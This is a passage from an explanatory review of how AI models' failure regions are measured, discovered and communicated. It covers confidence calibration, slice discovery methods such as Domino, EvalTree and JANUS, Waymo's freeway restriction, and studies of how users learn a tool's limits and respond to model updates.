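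That conclusion may be too strong. Tan and colleagues' probes still did better than chance at detecting consistent errors on a kind of question they had not been trained on. The ten models were also small and answered without reasoning. But the study is a good reason not to expect confidence training to expose confident errors in subjects the training did not cover.

### How far trained caution carries over

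Caution learned in training carries over only partly to new kinds of questions. The table compares models with and without this training, first on the kind of question used in training and then on other kinds. Lower is better for ECE and AURC, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Training | Measure | Familiar questions: before | After | New questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward (Damani and colleagues) | ECE | 53 | 3 | 40 | 21 |
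| Ranking reward (Luo and colleagues) | AURC | 60% | 44% | 44% | 41% |
| Selector (Terven and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

On six unfamiliar question sets, the calibration reward roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, to 21 points, while training on correctness alone raised it to 46. A gap of 21 points is still too large for a confidence threshold to be taken at face value. It is also unclear whether the reward helps models give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Damani and colleagues found that their reward raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 on those six sets, but when Luo and colleagues trained the same base model with it, AURC was slightly worse than with no training. Each group favours its own method, and the disagreement has not been resolved.

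The selector's ranking held up well when it moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, but its probabilities became unreliable. Of the answers it gave, 43% were wrong, although they were supposed to be at least 65% or 85% likely to be right, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The strict grading rejected some valid answers, but correcting those in a sample did not bring the score above zero. Developers could probably fix much of the problem by resetting the threshold with marked questions from the new source, which Terven and colleagues did not try.

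Later training can also make a model less cautious. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model for other purposes eroded its ability to abstain from answering. A company that fine-tunes a cautious model on its own documents should therefore test afterwards whether it still abstains when it should.

Luo and colleagues' medical test suggests how few questions a model can answer when the subject changes and the required accuracy is high. For the models trained on HotpotQA, they set thresholds on one half of a set of medical exam questions to reach 75% accuracy, then applied those thresholds to the other half. Of 1,273 questions, the model trained on ranking answered 38 and got 30 right. The model trained on calibration answered 18 and got 13 right, which is below the target, but with so few answers the difference between the two models could easily be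 chance. A clinic using either model would have to send at least 97% of the questions to a doctor.

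## How are regions of failure found before users meet them?

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, with full confidence, shows no sign of being wrong. But its errors may have something in common, such as a subject or a type of image. If testers mark many answers right or wrong and work out what the wrong ones share, they can describe a region of failure before users reach it.

### Breaking results down by task

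The simplest method is to sort test cases into categories and calculate accuracy for each. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the coding agents that its researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October 2026 the agents needed no human help to finish an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

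These figures show where agents need help, which is not quite the same as where they make errors that nobody notices. They also cover only the jobs researchers chose to give them. If researchers keep the hardest serving code for themselves, the agents' success rate on all serving code would be below 25%.

Breaking a model's results down by category reveals only the differences that those categories capture. Some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely partly on seeing a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. They often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, many of whom are still untreated and need the diagnosis most. A hospital that broke its results down by age, sex and scanner would not find this problem, and its records may not list which images show a drain.

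### Searching for errors that share a description

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups of cases, called slices, that share some recognisable attribute and on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method for images and medical recordings. Suppose a classifier that looks for birds in photographs often reports a bird when the picture shows only sky. Domino would search for that pattern as follows:

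1. **Embed.** Take labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on. A second model, trained on images and their captions, turns each photograph into a list of numbers. It turns phrases into similar lists, so that a picture of the sky ends up close to the word "sky".
2. **Slice.** Group photographs that are close together and also have the same correct label and the same prediction. One group might contain pictures of the sky labelled "no bird" that the classifier called "bird". A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the resemblance between pictures.
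3. **Describe.** Average the lists of numbers in the group, and subtract the average for the group's most common label, here "no bird". What remains represents what is unusual about these pictures. Domino compares it with thousands of phrases and returns the closest.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a known slice where the model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It was weaker on photographs in which the classifier relied on a misleading clue, as with the chest drains. On those photographs, sorting cases by their correct label and the model's prediction worked better. A radiologist who looked through all the missed collapsed lungs might well notice the absent drains without clustering.

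A method that misses nearly two thirds of known slices cannot rule out others in a model, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools may give a false sense of security.

The slices it finds may also be misleading. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites an evaluation of slice discovery with human participants, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which found that models often do no worse than usual on the complete set of cases that fit a slice's description. Suppose an animal classifier is wrong on 12% of all photographs, and a search returns 20 pictures of dogs in snow, 12 of them misclassified. If the test set contains another 180 pictures of dogs in snow, with 14 errors, the error rate on dogs in snow is 26 in 200, or 13%. The 60% error rate in the search results exaggerates the problem because the search grouped those 20 pictures partly by the classifier's mistakes. Testers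 should therefore collect every case that fits a description, or a fresh sample of them, before they warn anyone about it.

### Describing a language model's weaknesses

Language models make the describing step easier, because one model can describe another's failures. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the skill that each test question requires. It groups similar skills, then divides each group into smaller ones, to form a tree running from broad skills to single questions. A language model also describes each group. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of those that required counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that required analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

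The tree helps avoid descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. EvalTree reports a group as a weakness only if accuracy is significantly below a chosen level in the group and in each of its larger subgroups. If a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic arithmetic operations, the method searches further down the tree and may report "abstract algebra" instead.

A description can meet that test and still be of little use. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low at "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Few users could tell from this whether their question was affected. When the researchers read the conversations, they found many toxic requests, for which voters had preferred weaker models that complied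 over stronger ones that refused. These votes caused the low ranking, but users could not have learned that from the description.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Anyone who compares enough groups will find some with unusually many errors, even if a model's errors are spread at random. A tester who checks 100 properties unrelated to the errors at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false findings. Combining properties makes this much worse because it creates many more groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no properties, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, give 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, possible groups.

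*meval* (2025) warns against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. *SubROC* (2025) avoids this by searching for groups in one part of the data and testing them on the other, correcting for the number of tests. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests and leaves users to allow for this by choosing a stricter accuracy level.

In June 2026, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, proposed a check called JANUS that uses decoys:

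1. List yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "is long", before looking at the errors, and divide the questions into two sets.
2. On the first set, calculate how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes and no labels among the questions and calculate the difference again. Any difference for these decoys is due to chance.
4. Choose the smallest difference at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
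5. Keep a property only if the second set shows a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in step 4 is

share of false findings = (L / K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and D and R are the numbers of decoys and real properties that pass. Suppose there are 40 properties and 100 decoys. If five decoys show a difference of at least 15 points, about two of the real properties should do so by chance. If eight do, the estimated share of false findings is 25%, which is too high. At 20 points, one decoy and five real properties pass, so the share is 8% and the cutoff is acceptable.

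Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those that needed a short one. JANUS confirmed six failure patterns, but five of them involved long chains, so those five probably reflect a single weakness.

In simulated audits with the errors shuffled to remove any real pattern, JANUS still reported at least one false pattern up to 8.5% of the time. A standard correction for multiple tests, combined with the same check on a second set, reported one at most 1.6% of the time, and it found the same six patterns as JANUS in the real data. The decoys are easy to understand, but these results give little reason to prefer them to the older method.

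The same research shows that a small test can miss large differences in error rates. JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public question sets of 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to find a pattern in about 80% of simulations.

Testers therefore need a lot of data for each region. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a region's error rate is 20% when the rate elsewhere is 10%, an ordinary significance test needs about 200 cases from the region and 200 from outside it. If the region is one of 100 under test, a simple correction for multiple tests raises both numbers to about 470. If only one case in a hundred comes from the region, testers have to collect about 47,000 cases at random or deliberately look for cases from the region.

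### Probing for failures

Slice discovery can't find a failure that the test data do not contain, a limit *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges for its own method. Testers can instead write new cases meant to make the model fail, and increasingly they have another model write them.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing test questions and generates new ones in two ways. A broad search looks for topics unlike those already tried, and a narrow search makes small changes to a question, such as swapping one name for another. The question writer can search the web and run code to establish the right answer, so that fewer flawed questions count as failures of the model.

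The program has a limited number of questions, so it must divide them between places where it has already found failures and places it has hardly explored. It scores each option as

failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that option, N is the number of times it has tried all of them, and β sets how much exploration is worth. Suppose β is 1. One topic has produced 20 failures in 40 tries and another 3 failures in 10 tries. The first scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 and the second 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93, so the program tries the second topic next, although its failure rate is lower.

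Huang and colleagues then group the failures and have a language model describe each group. They give it typical failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. Without the correctly answered questions, which show where the weakness ends, the description could easily be too broad.

The groups depend on how the model fails as well as on what the question is about. This is useful to developers, who want to fix the cause. Users have to decide whether to trust an answer without knowing if it is wrong. A group description such as "stops one step before the end of a chain of lookups" helps them only if they can tell which questions need one.

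Failure rates from this kind of search are also a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. When ProbeLLM started from a general-knowledge test, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47% of ProbeLLM's questions and Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%, but the program was looking for questions they would fail. Testers who want to know how often a weakness will affect users need a separate sample of ordinary questions.

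Searches of this kind may keep finding new weaknesses for some time. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that another model will answer incorrectly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. It uncovered some weak skills only late in training, after exploiting more basic ones. A third model judged the answers, so some of those failures may be the judge's errors. People can help by checking whether particular cases belong to a suspected slice, as in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025).

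### Unfamiliar inputs

Testers can't probe every kind of case in advance, so some systems also check whether each new case resembles the training data. One common method for classifiers works like this:

1. Run the classifier on its training cases and store its activations from a late layer.
2. For a new case, measure the distance from its activations to those of the nearest training cases.
3. Flag the case if this distance is greater than it is for, say, 95% of ordinary cases that the classifier did not train on.

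This is a novelty filter of the kind described earlier, so it misses errors on familiar cases. The slices in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, for example, all came from the same source as the training data. The filter can also raise false alarms, because a model may be right on unfamiliar cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 74 of 80 short-chain questions about tables made up for the experiment.

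Suppose a medical classifier handles 1,000 cases, 100 of them from a new type of scanner. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the familiar ones, whether the classifier is right or wrong.

| Cases | Number | Errors | Flagged | Errors among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 60 | 45 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 135 | 39 |

The detector is very good at recognising the new scanner, yet it misses 61 of the 100 errors, and 96 of its 135 flags are on correct answers. A perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would still miss the 60 errors on familiar ones.

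A distance-based detector may also miss cases where a classifier has learned the wrong clue. If a classifier recognises collapsed lungs mainly by the chest drain, its activations for an untreated patient, who has no drain, may be much like those for a healthy one. The distance would then be small, and the detector would not flag the case.

It is harder to tell what is unfamiliar to a chatbot, because developers rarely publish their training text. Even a question about a familiar person can lead to a confident error, as Cheang and colleagues found with association-based errors.

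### Limiting use to validated conditions

Another approach is to limit a system to its validated uses. Makers of self-driving cars call the approved conditions the operational design domain, which can cover the area, type of road, weather and time of day. Waymo's experience in November 2026 shows how a company can withdraw one part of that domain.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction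 zones where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It continued rides on city streets, which makes sense if the problem is specific to freeways, but a car that misjudges a closed freeway lane might also misjudge a closed street.

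A restriction often has to cover more than the error region itself, because its boundary must be easy to recognise in advance. Construction closures affect only a small part of the freeways, but a rule that cars must avoid closures would depend on the ability that had just failed. With a ban on all freeways, the company can check whether a route complies before the ride begins.

Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but the cars kept entering construction zones. The department will lift the new restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. In the meantime, the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence in the conditions where the cars failed, with a person ready to take over.

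Limiting a chatbot this way is harder because users can type anything. A company could use a second model to block questions outside a validated list, but that model would sometimes misjudge which questions belong on the list.

### When the model changes

All of these results go out of date when the models are updated. In March 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 13% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without any help from a researcher. In October, they finished 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may have improved by less than this. Even so, a researcher who relied on the March figure in October would probably have done some work by hand that an agent could have finished.

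Developers can also use a list of weaknesses to decide what further training a model needs. Zeng and colleagues generated extra training problems for the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and accuracy on mathematics rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same amount of general training. Developers then need new test questions, because the model may have learned to solve problems like the old ones without acquiring the broader skill.

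An update can also create new weaknesses, so retesting only the known ones is not enough. A developer who tracks 50 regions with 200 cases each has to mark 10,000 answers after every update. This is cheap when a program can check the answers, as with arithmetic, but slow and expensive when a doctor has to read them.

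## How do users learn the limits of a tool?

A list of a model's failures helps only the people who have read it. Most users have to work out a tool's limits from the answers they happen to check. Whether they succeed depends partly on the tool, because some patterns of error are much easier to learn than others.

### Learning an error region by trial and error

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues studied how users learn a tool's limits with a game set on an assembly line. Players saw a series of objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size, and had to decide whether each one was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing.

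Players lost four times as much for an error as they earned for a right answer, so by Chow's rule they should have accepted a recommendation from the AI, Marvin, only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could learn to recognise defects, and players could get a high score only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

Players did learn, but slowly. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its answers on small blue circles. After several more losses, the player overrode those too, then made another mistake on a red one, and only then seemed to realise that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

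Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Scores were higher when the error region was simple, such as all red squares, than when it had two parts, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because each extra feature adds possible explanations for an error. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 regions defined by the values of two features, and six features allow 60.

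The researchers also varied how reliably Marvin's errors fell inside the region. The table shows the average value of accepting a recommendation in each version, calculated from the payoffs.

| Error rate inside the region | Error rate outside | Accepting inside | Accepting outside | Share of players choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
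| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Players hardly learned when Marvin also made mistakes outside the region. Those mistakes made the pattern harder to see. Players also had less to gain from finding it, because accepting a recommendation outside the region earned only 1 cent on average.

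Most real tools resemble the last row. ChatGPT Health sometimes gave the asthma patient the right advice, and it also made errors on other subjects. The game was easier than real life because players learned the result of each decision immediately. Someone who follows bad medical advice may get better anyway and never find out that the advice was wrong.

### What experience fails to teach

Users can miss even a very lopsided pattern of errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging from clips of mouse brains whether blood in a vessel is flowing or has stalled. The researchers added a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. For one group, 90% of its errors were stalled vessels that it called flowing. For another, 90% were flowing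 vessels that it called stalled, and for the rest the errors were evenly split.

The players labelled 40 clips with the assistant and saw the right answer after each one, then labelled 40 more without feedback. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. Most (62%) thought it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels, whichever version they had used. Of the 33 players who had used a version that made more errors on one kind of vessel and who answered this question, only nine correctly said which kind it was.

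They had seen only ten errors with feedback, so longer experience might have taught them more. But some players managed the errors well without being able to describe them. They rejected about two thirds of the assistant's wrong recommendations when most of those were false reports of a stall, and about half when most were missed stalls. Working alone, players were better at recognising flowing vessels (75% right) than stalled ones (57%), so they could often see that a reported stall was not there. A user's own skill can therefore make up for not knowing where a tool fails, but only when the user can judge the question, which the asthma patient could not.

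People also seem to start with the wrong idea of how an AI's abilities relate to one another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the actual scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems and the other people for accuracy on each topic.

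Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to infer from the estimates what abilities participants thought the other player had. This method from educational testing explains a score by the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than another person's, although the real scores were about equally uneven for both.

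Feedback only partly corrected this. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, their estimates for the stronger AI systems were still about 0.6 questions per set higher than their estimates for equally accurate people. Their estimates for each topic also stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strong and overrated it where it was weak.

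A similar effect appears when people move from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This carry-over did not help them, because the assistant's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the next. Some carry-over is still reasonable when a user has only a system's earlier work to judge it by.

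Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends. The rule used here was

new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

where p is the starting estimate, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen so far, and S is the number of observations that the starting estimate is worth. Suppose someone starts at 70%, with S equal to 10, and sees the assistant get three of ten grammar questions right. The rule gives (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. Someone who moves half as far ends up at 60%, which is twice the assistant's real accuracy. Even a perfect learner with this starting estimate would need far more than ten questions to get close to 30%.

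That average combines two very different reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the rule recommends. The second figure leaves out every estimate that did not move, so it doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Someone whose belief falls from 70% to 68% may also not bother to move the slider. But a designer who knew only the average might conclude that every error changes users' estimates slightly, when many errors seem not to change them.

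### From one answer to another task

No user can test a chatbot on every subject, so people judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 examples of these judgments for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate.

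For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. When people did change their estimates, they tended to reason as they might about another person. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. Wrong answers also seemed to change estimates more often than right ones. A statistical model fitted to these judgements predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

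These inferences work fairly well for people, whose skills tend to come in familiar combinations, but language models often break the pattern. After Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, participants expected more of it on basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

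A more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only those questions, and gets 100 right answers. The user wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the first model.

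Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, scoring each by how well its results matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for users willing to rely on a model they thought was at least 50% likely to be right. For users who required 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. With such a strict requirement, the score depends almost entirely on what people expect on questions the model gets wrong. People see more correct answers from a more accurate model, which can raise their expectations on those questions too. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the models is tiny and comes from predicted beliefs on 500 pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that the effect is large.

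A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group provides stronger evidence that people can be misled in this way. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks within the model's ability, those consultants worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a business problem beyond the model's ability, in which the right recommendation depended on details in interview notes as well as a spreadsheet. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve that problem than those who did not.

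The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do, which doesn't match how difficult tasks seem to people. The result shows that trained professionals may not notice when they have crossed this boundary, even on work they can do well themselves. It doesn't show how often consultants run into such problems, because the researchers picked one that GPT-4 would fail on.

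If people expect an AI to find the same tasks easy as they do, a failure on an easy task should put them off more than a failure on a hard one. Two earlier studies found that people did think a system was less accurate after it made an error on an easy task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether such errors also change what people do. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

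| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even price if the error rate stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions.

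Participants bid an average of 23 cents after the tool made errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after it made errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear, and both patterns were clear in this experiment. But we can't tell from the average bid whether participants had learned the pattern. Someone who had would bid less for the kind of diagram the tool got wrong and more for the other kind, and the two changes could cancel out.

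Some evidence suggests that an obvious mistake makes people take less notice of an AI's next recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their judgement on the next task 10.7% of the time after a recommendation that looked plainly wrong to them, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between participants and tasks, because people who rarely changed their minds also saw more recommendations that looked wrong to them.

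### Telling users where a model fails

Since users don't reliably learn a tool's limits from experience, developers could tell them what testers have found. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this approach with 225 participants. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the AI plus short descriptions of where it failed.

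All participants who used the AI were told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one error region and one of five in another. The third group saw a note beside each case from these regions, for example that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of review, so they didn't have to remember or recognise the regions themselves.

On reviews and birds, people with both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But this comparison combines the benefits of the AI and the descriptions. Adding the descriptions to the AI did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, though with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed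 a moderate improvement.

The descriptions helped most clearly with telling apart two similar kinds of woodpecker. People working alone could usually do this, but those with the AI often accepted its wrong answers. When they also had the descriptions, they relied on their own judgment again.

The descriptions didn't significantly help with the fake reviews in the error regions. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do with the warning, since people are poor at spotting fake reviews. But there were only two possible answers, so if an AI is right about 20% of reviews of a certain type, choosing the opposite answer gives 80% accuracy, even for someone who can't spot a fake. Participants seem not to have done this consistently. Telling them that the opposite answer was usually right would have been more useful.

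Another approach is to train users with chosen examples before they start using the tool. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds cases where a model fails, groups them with similar cases, and uses them to teach people how the model behaves. The examples can show failures that nobody has described. But users have to work out the rule themselves and may make it too narrow, like the player who at first distrusted only small red circles. Showing them similar cases that the model gets right can also help.

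Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, used contrasting examples of this kind in a version of the computer game StarCraft II. Players defended a base and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI helper, which the researchers had built to fail in specific ways. One version of the helper stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

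The players watched replays of good and bad performance, read aloud explanations of the helper's actions and discussed what they meant. Afterwards they understood the helper better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. Some players also found that they could keep using the helper if they moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left, which prevented the failure. To do this, they had to know what triggered the failure, not just that it happened about a third of the time.

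Wrong ideas about the helper were hard to correct. Some players saw a few failures, decided the AI was "terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, for example as "scared of the big enemies". These players had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and the researchers think this gave them firm expectations of how a game's AI should behave.

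The researchers in this experiment chose exact rules for when the model would fail, so an explanation could describe its failures completely. Developers seldom know a real model's failures that well. A hospital could still copy the training by showing doctors pairs of similar scans, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong.

### When an update moves the errors

Users who have learned where a model fails can lose that advantage when its developer improves it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this,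 so she may keep trusting the model on those patients and make wrong decisions about them.

The payoffs in the assembly-line game show how much damage an update can do. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, and a player has learned to override Marvin on exactly those 20. An update then cuts the errors to 15, but all of them are on objects that Marvin used to get right.

| Situation | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Overridden | Earnings per 100 objects |
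|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, error region learned | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| New model, old habits | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| New model, new error region learned | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |

Until the player adjusts, they earn $3.00 less per 100 objects with the better model. Once they have learned the new region, they earn 20 cents more per 100 objects. A player who keeps the old habits for 100 objects and then switches perfectly needs another 1,500 objects to make up the loss.

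Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of update on real players. Each game lasted 150 rounds, and the update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after the 75th. Some players got an update that only removed errors, so that Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. Their scores improved. Others got an update that introduced new errors, and they scored lower than players whose Marvin had not changed. They had only 75 rounds left to benefit from the higher accuracy, so the same update might have helped in a longer game.

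Ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models performed better overall in all six comparisons, but they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old models had got right.

Developers can reduce this problem by adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss:

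new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on examples the old model got right

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it to 1 counts an error twice if the old model got that example right. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance, but further gains reduced performance more.

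A new error does harm only where users had learned to trust the model, and a developer with millions of users can't know what each has learned. Cabrera and colleagues suggest publishing new descriptions of a model's behaviour with each update. The doctor would only need to hear that the new model is less reliable than the old one on elderly patients.

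## Do people respond well to a model's expressed uncertainty?

Someone who doesn't know where a chatbot fails can still judge each answer by how sure it sounds. This works only if the wording reflects the model's confidence and readers adjust their beliefs and decisions by about the right amount.

### Two gaps between models and readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For short trivia questions, they used GPT-4o, with P(True) as its confidence. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability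 that each answer was right. Of the 301 participants, 122 read the models' default explanations.

The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely readers' beliefs about its accuracy do. For all three models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher for readers than for the model. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' ECE was about 29 points, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

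The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had one of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' confidence was a fairly good signal of which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of that signal from the explanations.

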